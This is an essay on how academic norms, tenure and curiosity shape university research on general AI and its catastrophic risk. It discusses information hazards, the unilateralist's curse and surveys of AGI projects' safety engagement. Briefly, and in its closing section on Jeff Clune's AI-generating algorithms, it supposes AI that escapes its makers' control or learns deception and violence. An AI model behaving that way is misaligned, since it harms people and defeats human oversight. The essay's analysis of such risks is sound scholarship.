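# Curiosity, Academic Norms and Catastrophic Risk in University Research on General AI

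## Open inquiry, tenure and dangerous knowledge

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at or above human level. Researchers define the threshold differently. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, requires a system that can quickly learn nearly any intellectual task people do and match an intelligent human at it. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, complain that the term has no consistent definition and is used loosely as the opposite of "narrow" AI, which is trained for a specific task. University scientists have pursued machine intelligence since the 1950s, and many have defended the work as curiosity-driven research, justified by the value of knowing the answer rather than by an expected use.

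Pursuing general AI also carries catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. General AI could cause such harm by escaping its makers' control or by obeying someone who wants to do damage. Nielsen, who wrote a book on neural networks and later considered taking it offline, thinks the power a system confers matters more than who controls it. In some fields that handle dangerous material, researchers have developed a hazard norm, a shared expectation that they will limit, delay or review work that could cause serious harm.

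University AI researchers trained under long-standing expectations about publishing openly and what earns tenure. A professor who pays no attention to catastrophic risk may be absorbed in a research problem, may be responding to what universities reward, may never have encountered the arguments, or may have weighed them and disagreed. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside.

### Merton's four norms

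The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of what scientists expect of one another in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He took the goal of science to be extending certified knowledge, and described four norms that serve it. Scientists learn these norms by example, enforce them with sanctions and come to feel them as conscience. The danger Merton had in mind was political attack on science, and he used Nazi "Aryan" physics as a running example. In a footnote added later, he remarked that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work, but he did not add a fifth norm to address those consequences.

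The norm most relevant to risky work is the sharing of findings, which Merton called "communism" in the sense of common ownership. Under this norm, a discovery belongs to the community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition, so secrecy is a violation. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important results unpublished. People esteemed his talent, but Aldous Huxley thought such a man selfish and antisocial. According to Merton, scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result for the public's sake is therefore open to the same criticism as Cavendish and owes colleagues an explanation that they would not expect from someone who published it.

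Universalism is the rule that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the race, nationality or standing of the person making it, and that scientific careers are open to anyone with talent. This rule is hard to reconcile with sharing a hazardous method only with vetted laboratories. It also protects people who warn of catastrophe, because a warning deserves the same test whether it comes from a prize-winner or an amateur.

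Merton attributed scientists' disinterestedness to an institution that rewards honest conduct, because fellow experts can check the results. He rejected the search for special motives, since scientists may act from a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity, altruism or many other motives. Altmeyer and colleagues instead follow a common reading that defines the norm as the absence of self-interested motives. On Merton's account, the norm neither excuses nor condemns risky research done out of curiosity. Expert checking catches fraud and error, so a result that is both true and dangerous passes easily.

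Under organised scepticism, scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, and they exempt no subject from examination. A sceptical AI researcher can fairly ask both for evidence that general AI would be catastrophic and for evidence that it would be safe. The norm favours publication in one respect, because researchers cannot scrutinise work they cannot see.

These are ideals, and later sociologists described counter-norms that working scientists also follow, such as secrecy and stubborn attachment to one's own theory. Altmeyer and colleagues still see the ideals in double-blind peer review and the open-science movement, and they note that AI researchers adopted early sharing of papers and code with particular energy.

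### Recognition and tenure

Merton's scientist works for recognition, which depends on publishing, and universities reward recognition with jobs. In the United States, a new assistant professor serves a probationary period, usually of six or seven years. Near the end, the department compiles a record of the candidate's papers, where they appeared, how often other researchers cite them, and the grants the candidate has won, with some account of teaching and service. Senior academics elsewhere write confidential assessments, colleagues vote, and the university decides. Successful candidates receive tenure, a post with no end date from which the university can dismiss them only for adequate cause, such as serious misconduct, or in a financial emergency. Those who fail normally have to leave. Tenure is meant to let professors pursue slow or unpopular questions without fear for their salary. Arrangements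 differ elsewhere. Britain abolished tenure for new appointments in 1988, though permanent contracts remain common there.

Tenure protects professors only after they have spent years satisfying other people's judgement of what counts as good work. Whether they then use that protection to study catastrophic risk is an empirical question, but there is a plausible reason they might not. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) observes that some topics attract crackpots, and that serious academics may avoid those topics for fear of looking flaky. The most able researchers then neglect an important subject, or approach it with heavy formalism and costly apparatus that a crank could not imitate, even where simpler methods would work better. Bostrom offers this as a possibility and gives no measurements. If it does happen, academics may neglect catastrophic risk without anyone having considered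 it and dismissed it.

### Three arguments for free inquiry

Academics seldom feel a need to defend open inquiry. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, an essay published in the 1970s, calls it a basic belief of most university faculty that nobody should constrain inquiry arbitrarily. Three arguments support this belief, and they are worth considering separately because they fail at different points.

One argument for open inquiry is that knowledge is good in itself. Kitcher makes this case on behalf of people he calls the scientific faithful in *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. When American physicists asked for public money to build the superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, they could offer few practical uses for it. They wanted to find out what matter is made of. The faithful hold that this would be worth knowing in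 the same way as the history of life on earth, and that to shun knowledge because it might appal us betrays something in our humanity. According to Merton, seventeenth-century natural philosophers had to justify science by its economic usefulness and its service to the glory of God, and only after a long run of success could their successors treat it as an end in itself.

It is hard to deny that knowledge has some value of this kind, but it is difficult to decide how much weight to give it. Kitcher points out that scientists seek significant truths rather than just any truth. What they find significant reflects past practical projects and present interests, so there is no single grand enterprise whose value overrides everything else. Even harmless research uses talent and money that could have done some good elsewhere.

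The second argument is that research can have uses nobody foresees. Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made it in a 1939 essay, "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". He credited radio to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who worked out the physics with no thought of a use, and treated Guglielmo Marconi's invention as the inevitable last step. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, turned the idea into a policy recommendation in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He argued that government should pay for basic research and leave scientists free to choose their questions, since practical advances draw on knowledge that nobody gathered for that purpose. Kitcher's faithful add that breeding experiments on fruit flies eventually led to medical genetics.

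If nobody can predict the benefits of a discovery, nobody can predict its harms either, so the argument from unforeseeability must also assume that surprises have mostly been good and will continue to be. Nor does the argument apply when the use of a discovery is obvious in advance. Kitcher imagines research showing how to combine broccoli, bananas and bluefish into an explosive far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks even committed defenders of the argument would concede that the scientist should stop, though they would call the case extreme. The argument fits general AI awkwardly, because the people who want to build it generally have a fair idea of what a machine with human-level abilities could do.

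Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the third argument in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle, who do best when each watches what the others have fitted and picks the next piece accordingly. If one person directs them, the group becomes only as effective as that person. Polanyi concluded that science advances fastest when scientists coordinate by mutual adjustment and judge one another's work, with no outside authority setting the direction.

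Polanyi's argument for scientific self-government concerns how quickly and reliably a community finds things out, and gives no reason to expect that its findings will be safe or that it will notice if they are not. Bostrom suggests that scholars are very likely to be biased towards their own field, and that outsiders should therefore have a say in which areas of knowledge to promote. Polanyi's defenders can answer that outside control has a bad record too. *Threats to Freedom of Scientific Inquiry* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, describes a freedom that scientists had largely won by 1900 and that fascist and communist ideology then threatened again. People with that history in mind see a proposal to restrain research as another ideological threat.

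### The case for limits

In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged freedom of inquiry, though he acknowledged that for a scientist to do so "is akin to heresy". Full freedom was easy to champion when knowledge was scant and technology feeble. Science has since given people great powers, and Sinsheimer thought the case for full freedom should be re-examined for that reason.

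The philosopher Hans Jonas made the same observation about ethics as a whole. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that the technology of the previous half-century had changed what ethics must address. Earlier moral codes dealt mainly with nearby people and near-term effects, whereas modern technology can alter the conditions of life for generations not yet born. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he derived from this the rule that where the existence of humanity is at stake, the bad forecast should get more weight than the good one. Critics have long objected that this rule, applied strictly, would stop nearly anything, since someone can always describe a way it could end in catastrophe.

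Philip Kitcher's "An Argument About Free Inquiry" (1997), which he developed further in a 2001 book, begins from John Stuart Mill, whom scientists like to quote in defence of free research. Kitcher reads Mill as valuing free speech for the sake of a deeper freedom, that of each person to choose and pursue a good life. Scientists therefore cannot use Mill to defend research that damages this deeper freedom for some people.

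Kitcher then describes a society where one group lives markedly worse than the rest, partly because people once believed its members were naturally unfit for certain roles. Officially, no one holds this belief any more, but traces of it survive. Suppose a field of science could produce evidence bearing on it. Evidence that seemed to favour the old belief would revive it and make the group's lives worse, while evidence against it would improve little. Suppose also that the question is so hard that the evidence will probably be indecisive. A careful judge would then put the probability of the old belief at about 0.5, but most people, being biased, would put it close to 1. The group can therefore expect harm from the research and no real benefit. If one ought not to make badly-off people worse off, one ought not to do the research. Kitcher thought that some work on sex, race and inherited ability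 met these conditions.

Kitcher expected critics to object that Galileo and Darwin would have failed the same test. He replied that they opposed beliefs almost everyone around them held, so bias ran against their conclusions, whereas researchers who claim innate racial differences say openly what many people already suspect. He also did not want a ban, because prejudiced people would conclude that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth. That leaves restraint to the researcher's own conscience. He doubted this would work, because the people drawn to such research are the most likely to find reasons to reject his premises, a problem that extends well beyond his examples.

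The argument needs some changes to apply to general AI. The harm Kitcher describes comes from biased people misreading doubtful evidence, whereas a dangerous technology does harm because the science behind it is right. The principle that expected harm to other people can outweigh the value of knowing still applies, but the dispute is now about how large the expected harm is, and competent people disagree widely about that.

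In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everybody else to avoid recklessness, which is knowingly running an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. The duty covers only what a competent colleague could reasonably foresee, so on this standard few physicists of 1930 bear any blame for Hiroshima. What is foreseeable can change quickly, however, and Bostrom thinks the example of the physicist Leo Szilard shows that much of the profession's ignorance of the danger was avoidable as early as 1933. Kitcher makes a similar argument about "pure" research. He holds that a scientist who claims to care only about the truth, when it ought to be obvious that others will use it harmfully, is at the very least deceiving himself.

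The strongest reply accepts nearly all of this but objects to what would happen if researchers acted on it. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012) attributes the reply to the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin. If conscientious researchers accept Kitcher's conclusion and leave a field, those who remain will be the ones he did not persuade, and their work will probably do more harm than the work of those who left. Talisse and Aikin add that nobody can plan a long research programme if they have a duty to drop a topic whenever an unforeseen connection turns up. Kitcher answered in 2007 that nobody would take up some of the abandoned projects, and that conscientious scientists could still expose the errors of those who carried on.

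The strength of the reply depends on how many others can do the work. If dozens of laboratories can, one professor's abstention changes little and the field loses a careful voice, but if only a handful of people have the skill, abstention may delay the result by years. The reply is also weaker against a hazard norm than against outright abstention, since people who delay or review their work stay in the field. Cordero (2005) argues on different grounds, in *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry*, that some of Kitcher's key premises are unconvincing. Eigi would rely on open criticism from a diverse community to expose biased research. This is a good remedy for bad science, but it cannot make a true and dangerous result less dangerous.

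### Information hazards

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and merely showing that something is possible can lead others to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when experts discuss the most potent of many possible ways of doing harm, which shortens an adversary's search even if every fact is already in print. A journal editor who cuts the methods section therefore removes the data hazard but may leave the other two.

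Secrecy can also do harm. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it, and Bostrom repeats the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that insiders use secrets for their own advancement. Bostrom thinks the right response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could wear away fragile norms of truth-seeking.

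The same paper classes general AI as a development hazard, which arises when progress in a field gives people or machines dangerous new abilities. Bostrom calls the creation of AI with superhuman general reasoning an existential risk. The hazard also hinders debate about that risk. Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen, but Nielsen notes that people who could attempt one hesitate to write it down in case somebody uses it. He adds that any route to catastrophe a human can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. He traces much of the disagreement to people's hunches about whether science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group devastate humanity. He suggests that people acquire these hunches over thousands of hours of training in one discipline, so two honest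 experts can disagree before either has made an argument.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups hold the same hazardous result, each can publish it without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that publication then happens too often, even if every group cares only about the common good. Its historical examples include Joseph Rotblat, the Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Rotblat at first decided to tell no one, and others may well have done the same. When war came, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which according to the paper set off the British bomb project.

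In their model each of N groups estimates the value of publishing, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. A group publishes if its estimate comes out positive. Suppose the true value is negative, and let p be the chance that a single group's error is large enough to make it look positive. All N groups hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is

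P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a result, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 88%. With five groups it would be 41%. This can happen without any group being reckless, since each is right nine times out of ten. The result gets out because the most optimistic group decides for everybody, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

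The 88% figure assumes that the groups make errors independently. Research groups read the same papers and train under the same professors, so their errors tend to be correlated. If all 20 groups always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be 10%, the same as for one group. If the errors follow a bell curve and any two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 52%. The average number of groups that publish is two in each case, but correlated mistakes happen on fewer occasions, with more groups making them each time.

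That is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, groups that think alike may share a bias towards optimism, which would raise p. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, treat this bias as a separate problem because it would mislead even a single group. Second, correlation makes voting a weaker remedy. If the 20 independent groups voted and kept to the result, a majority would wrongly choose publication less than once in a million times. If they all think identically, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single group.

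Bostrom and colleagues consider several remedies besides voting. Groups could pool their evidence, though sometimes the dispute is about whether to share it. Each group could also require a margin of safety. In one version of the model, where true values vary as widely as the errors, each of two groups should act only if it estimates a benefit above 0.54 standard deviations. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. Or groups could defer to an existing institution, such as the journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for material that could be misused. The general rule, which Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, is that each group should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias.

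The main objection is historical. Mavericks who ignored their peers brought about much of what people now count as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, builds a full defence of unilateral action on such cases and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars of earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so a push towards acting alone benefited them.

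Scientists today face less of that restraint, and prizes go to whoever publishes first. The model leaves out such rewards because everyone in it acts for the common good. If the hope of credit raised each of the 20 independent groups' chance of publishing from 10% to 15%, the chance that at least one would publish would be 96%.

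## What general AI projects say they are for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, has twice tried to list every active project to build general AI and record what each says about its purpose and safety. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects. The academic projects tended to say that their goal was to advance knowledge, and they were less likely than companies to be active on safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries.

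Fitzgerald and colleagues argued that a team with intellectual motives is more likely to see building AGI as worthwhile in itself and to pay little attention to its possible effects on the world. If so, projects whose stated aim is to advance knowledge, which the surveys call an "intellectualist" goal, should engage less with safety than projects that aim to help people. Readers can check this by counting projects, since the 2020 survey describes each one individually.

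### How the surveys found and coded projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues started their 2020 search with the 2017 list and added projects from the AGI field's journal and conference, earlier technical reviews, readers' suggestions and keyword searches. They also searched Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project qualified if it was working towards AGI and had been publicly active between 2018 and 2020, even if only through a blog post.

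They set the threshold for AGI below human level and included any AI meant to reason across many domains, even if it was not very sophisticated. Cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind's structure, therefore qualified, as did brain simulations. ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human cognition that researchers can run as a program. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, was building a digital reconstruction of the mouse brain.

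For each project, the authors recorded seven attributes: type of institution, whether the code was open, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement on safety, and size. Thirty-three projects published at least some code, nine had identifiable military connections, and 32 were based in the United States. Most were small. Fifty-three had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, while the largest, such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, had more than 100.

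Only explicit statements by a project or its members counted as evidence of its goals, and a project could have several. An intellectualist goal could be to build AGI as an achievement or to use it to find things out. A humanitarian goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, such as by curing disease or ending poverty. A few projects aimed to make a profit or to benefit animals, ecosystems or artificial beings, and 18 stated no goal that could be classified.

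Each project received one of four safety ratings. "Active" meant dedicated work on AGI safety, "moderate" meant that the project acknowledged the issue without working on it, "dismissive" meant that it argued the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" meant that there was too little information to judge. Active and moderate projects counted as engaged on safety, and all others as not engaged. Of the 72 projects, 30 were engaged and 42 were not. Only four of those 42 were dismissive, and the other 38 were unspecified.

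### Knowledge at universities, humanity at companies

Of the 15 projects that were at least partly academic, 12 (80%) stated intellectualist goals. Of the 45 that were at least partly corporate, 26 (58%) stated humanitarian goals. Many projects stated both kinds of goal, so universities and companies were less opposed than they appear from these percentages. Six of the 15 academic projects (40%) stated humanitarian goals. The Human Brain Project, a European consortium, wanted to understand cognition and also hoped to study diseases and reduce experiments on animals.

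The main difference is that companies seldom mentioned knowledge as a goal. Among projects based only at universities, 10 of 13 (77%) stated an intellectualist goal, compared with 10 of 42 (24%) among those based only at companies. If goals were unrelated to the type of institution, a gap this large would occur about one time in a thousand (Fisher's exact test), so chance is a poor explanation.

Six of the 15 academic projects had military connections, mostly funding from bodies such as the US Office of Naval Research, and all six stated intellectualist goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that the projects and their universities set these goals, rather than the military. That seems right, but it also means that a project could describe itself as pure inquiry while its funder had applications in mind.

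### Attention to safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that academic projects had done especially little about safety. Their own counts give this weak support.

| | Purely academic (13 projects) | Purely corporate (42 projects) | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an intellectualist goal | 10 (77%) | 10 (24%) | 0.001 |
| Engaged on safety (active or moderate) | 5 (38%) | 19 (45%) | 0.76 |
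| Active on safety | 4 (31%) | 9 (21%) | 0.48 |

The gap in engagement is seven percentage points, and randomly shuffling the projects would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. Each of the 13 academic projects accounts for nearly eight points, so the gap amounts to less than one project. If only dedicated safety work counts, the universities have the higher rate, but that gap could easily be due to chance too.

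Sorting the projects by goal gives a wider gap, in the direction Fitzgerald and colleagues predicted. Of the 11 projects whose only stated goal was intellectualist, 4 (36%) engaged with safety, compared with 11 of the 20 (55%) whose only goal was humanitarian. A gap this large would occur by chance 46% of the time. Including projects with mixed goals narrows the gap. Of the 26 projects that mentioned knowledge at all, 9 (35%) engaged with safety, compared with 21 of the other 46 (46%).

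Curiosity may not be the cause of the gap by goal, even if the gap is real. Of the 18 projects with no classifiable goal, 7 (39%) engaged with safety, about the same rate as the purely intellectualist projects, so the humanitarian projects are the ones that stand out. A team that publishes a page about helping humanity has an obvious place to mention safety, so both statements may come from a habit of writing for the public. University projects don't lower the intellectualist rate either. Six of the 11 purely intellectualist projects were at least partly academic, and three of those six engaged with safety, compared with one of the other five.

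These tests do not show that universities and companies were equally attentive. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 37 points in the companies' favour to 24 points in the universities'. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the 24 engaged projects would have had to split into 2 at universities and 22 at companies. The tests could therefore have missed a moderate difference in either direction. They also treat every project as independent, but Henry Markram founded both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and two of the academic projects came from one research group at Temple University.

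Fitzgerald and colleagues also describe a cluster of academic projects that had intellectualist goals and did not engage with safety. Seven projects fit this description: ACT-R, Blue Brain, CLARION, the Human Brain Project, NiHa, Sigma and Soar. Another five academic projects had intellectualist goals but did engage with safety. Academic projects did tend to have intellectualist goals, but 58% of those that had them (7 of 12) did not engage with safety, the same share as among all projects (42 of 72).

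### What the ratings miss

All eight purely academic projects that counted as not engaged were unspecified, and the four dismissive projects were all companies. The only evidence that some academics neglected safety is therefore that no statement from them was found, though at least one of their projects had made one.

Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University led AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent. The 2020 survey rates the project unspecified, although Hutter had co-written *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which lists the known safety problems of AGI and surveys research on solving them. Re-rating AIXI alone would raise the academic figure to 6 of 13, or 46%, one percentage point above the companies' figure. Fitzgerald and colleagues made a similar correction for Leabra, a model of the brain's neural processing, changing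 its 2017 rating from unspecified to active because the first survey had overlooked a paper on making brain-like AGI safer.

Researchers may have opinions about catastrophic risk even when their projects state none. Sigma's rating is unspecified, but Paul Rosenbloom, who led the project at the University of Southern California, said in a 2013 interview that he questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible. He also considered what might follow if it was, though he said he had no particular expertise on the matter. Other researchers may have seen no connection between their work and catastrophe. Someone who simulates a mouse brain to learn about neurons, for example, might reasonably be surprised to appear in a survey of AGI projects.

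Companies could get a good rating for doing very little. Cognitive Science & Solutions was rated "active" because it called its AI trustworthy, explainable and reliable. Cyc, a long-running attempt to give computers common sense, was rated "active" because a partner firm advertised that experts could review its reasoning. CommAI was rated "moderate" because Facebook, its parent company, had helped found an industry partnership that expressed concern about safety. Monad, whose founder held that nobody needs to think about safety if AGI is properly created, was also rated "moderate".

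Discounting those four would leave 15 of 42 companies engaged, or 36%. A stricter reader might also discount Animats, an academic project whose rating cites a single page of a 2018 paper, which would leave the universities at 4 of 13, or 31%. Whether universities or companies have the higher share therefore depends on a few judgement calls.

Stated goals have a similar weakness, since they may differ from real ones. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 were at least partly corporate. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Prome, a small company, as humanitarian because its founder wrote of wanting to push humanity forward, and Graphen, which sells AI products to businesses, because it wanted to make an impact in real life. Academic conventions also affect how projects describe their goals. ACT-R's goal was classed as intellectualist because its website described academic research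 and did not mention wider effects. A page written for other scientists usually would not mention them, whatever its writers thought about the risks. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that stated goals may be unreliable and recommend interviews.

The survey's most serious problem is that it left out deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, unless a project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. It did so because there were far too many deep learning projects to examine one by one, and researchers disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI. The authors warned that if it could, the field would look substantially different.

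Today's most capable systems come from deep learning. University groups in Toronto, Montreal and elsewhere did much of the early work, but the survey does not cover them. Most of the academic projects it covers belonged to an older tradition of cognitive architectures and brain models, and few of them led to current systems. The survey included OpenAI and DeepMind, listing both as having humanitarian goals and rating both as active on safety. But its counts cannot show whether the professors whose methods these companies scaled up had considered the risk of catastrophe.

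### What academics wrote about the ethics of AGI

A discourse analysis published in 2021 looked at academics' writing instead of their projects. Its author searched a database for engineers and one for philosophers for work on the ethics of AGI, and found 81 articles and books: 38 from the engineering database, 39 from the philosophical one and 4 from both. The author read them closely, labelled passages by theme and compared the two literatures.

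The engineering and philosophical literatures agreed that the central ethical issue was existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Both also stressed obligations to future generations. They disagreed about who should be in charge. The engineering literature argued for giving technical experts more authority, on the grounds that voters and politicians were short-sighted and knew little about the technology. The philosophical literature argued for more public participation and questioned whether anyone could be an expert on a machine that did not yet exist.

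These articles do not show that academics in general were worried. A search for articles on the ethics of AGI finds people who already thought the subject worth writing about, and misses researchers who built such systems without writing about their ethics. Some of the writers also did not work at universities. The analysis accepted the 2020 survey's finding that academic projects paid less attention to safety, and described the academic debate as underdeveloped.

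The analysis is more useful as evidence about whether researchers were unfamiliar with the arguments for AGI risk. The author ran the searches in May 2019, using databases where academics would normally start a literature search. An engineer who wanted to know why anyone feared AGI could therefore have found several dozen publications in an ordinary technical database. Many researchers may still not have encountered the arguments, but by then that was because they had not looked or had seen no reason to look.

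### Who builds general AI now

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 15 academic AGI projects in 2020, down from 21 in 2017, when they applied their improved search methods to both years. Projects at private companies rose from 32 to 39. The academic decline came mostly from project leaders changing jobs or retiring. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee went into industry, Pat Langley left Stanford for the University of Auckland, and Stuart Shapiro of the State University of New York at Buffalo retired. Fitzgerald and colleagues still saw a role for university review boards that would assess risky AGI research, though a smaller one than in 2017.

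Industry produced 87 (92%) of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry and academia together produced five (5%), academia alone produced one, and other kinds of organisation produced two. Since 2014 Google has produced 191 notable models, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the most prolific universities, have produced 26 each. These figures come from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. The list is therefore not a census, and some of the models on it are not general-purpose, but the imbalance is too large for the selection to explain much of it.

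Few professors can train a frontier model, in large part because it takes so much computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the computation needed to train notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude, and that industry's models use the most. The world's total capacity for AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a university that kept the same computers for three years would end up with about a thirty-sixth of its original share of the total. Few professors can therefore prevent or delay a frontier model by declining to work on one.

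University researchers can still supply ideas. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Stanford HAI attributes this to careful pruning and selection of the training data. An academic group could discover a similar technique on modest equipment, and once it was published, any company could apply it with far more computing power. So for most university researchers, the decisions relevant to catastrophic risk are which methods to look for and whether to publish them.

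Universities also train the people who build these systems. According to the 2021 discourse analysis, most people working on AGI outside academia had academic training. A student who learns to ask about possible harms before starting a project, or to dismiss such questions as a distraction, may take that habit to a company with the means to build something dangerous.

Universities can also scrutinize AI models from outside the companies that develop them, although companies control much of the access. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with fully open code. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results and check safety claims. The most common form of release was access through an interface, which lets users query a model but not inspect its workings. The second most common form was unrestricted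 open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. Academics can inspect the workings of an open-weight model, but without the training code and data they often cannot tell why it behaves as it does.

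## One professor's case for self-improving AI, 2019 to 2026

The surveys of AGI projects could record only a line or two about each team's goals, but Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), has explained his at much greater length. In a 2019 paper, he argued that AI which invents better AI was worth pursuing out of scientific curiosity, but also called it more dangerous than the usual approach. In 2026, after co-founding a company to build it, he defended the work again without mentioning curiosity.

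Clune is only partly an academic example, because he often held a company job and a university job at the same time. His curriculum vitae lists two degrees in philosophy, professorships at the University of Wyoming and UBC, and research posts at Uber, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### AI-generating algorithms

According to Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), most AI researchers follow a "manual path". They invent components one at a time, such as a better memory module, and assume that somebody will eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them into a thinking machine. Clune doubted that science was then organised for that last step. It might take a team on the scale of the Apollo programme working for years, whereas researchers are usually rewarded for publishing a few papers a year in small groups.

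His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a program that starts from simple ingredients and learns everything else it needs to produce general AI. Evolution had shown that this could work, since a simple process eventually produced the human mind, though it took an unfathomable amount of computation. Clune also saw that learned parts kept replacing hand-made ones in machine learning. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 neural networks that learned their own detectors overtook the hand-designed ones.

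Clune said an AI-GA rests on three pillars. One is architecture search, in which the algorithm tries many neural network layouts and keeps those that learn well. Another is meta-learning, which improves how a network learns. The network learns a task in an inner loop, and an outer loop adjusts the network so that it will learn the next task faster. Evolution similarly produced brains that can learn within a single lifetime.

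The remaining pillar, which Clune thought the hardest and least studied, is generating the tasks and virtual worlds in which the networks learn. Nobody knows what sequence of lessons would turn a blank network into a general intelligence, and rewarding intelligence directly doesn't help at the start. Someone who bred bacteria for their scores on IQ tests would get nowhere, because every bacterium would get the same score. Clune wanted the algorithm to keep generating tasks a little harder than its current learners could manage. He and his colleagues had made a start with POET, a program that generates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them.

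### Curiosity and danger in one paper

Clune thought AI-GAs would probably reach general AI before the manual path did, though he was very unsure. Even if they did not, he thought it "intrinsically scientifically worthwhile" to ask how a simple algorithm in simple conditions can build itself up to general intelligence. Biologists have only one example of this, so they cannot tell which of its features mattered. Researchers might learn from many runs of an AI-GA which conditions intelligence needs, how often it arises under those conditions, and so how likely it is elsewhere in the universe. Clune expected different runs to produce different kinds of minds, with alien cultures that people could visit and learn from.

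This is a good argument from curiosity because Clune identifies a question that matters to people outside the field and explains why cheaper methods are unlikely to answer it. He also gave colleagues career reasons to work on the approach. With few competitors, they would run less risk of somebody else publishing first, and if learned systems kept replacing hand-made ones, they would be working on the approach that succeeded.

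He then devoted a section to the safety risks specific to his own approach, leaving aside whether anyone should build general AI at all. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people. Progress might look slow until somebody happened on the right combination of ingredients, and that person might not realise it until afterwards. The resulting AI would probably be harder to understand than one people had assembled piece by piece. Its values would also be less likely to match human ones, especially if researchers copied the competitive side of evolution and so rewarded deception or violence. Clune also worried that the simulated creatures might suffer during the process.

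He concluded that AI-GA research is "more dangerous", and acknowledged that readers could fairly ask why he was recruiting people to it. He replied that technology has done more good than harm, though he conceded that this one might be the exception. He thought society would be better prepared if it knew about the path and its risks. He also doubted that people would leave the fastest route to general AI unused, since he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity could have invented and didn't. He had discussed publication at length with very intelligent people who disagreed with him, and he respected their view, but he went ahead. Under the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues propose for such cases, he should have treated their disagreement as a reason to hold back, even if he thought he could answer their arguments.

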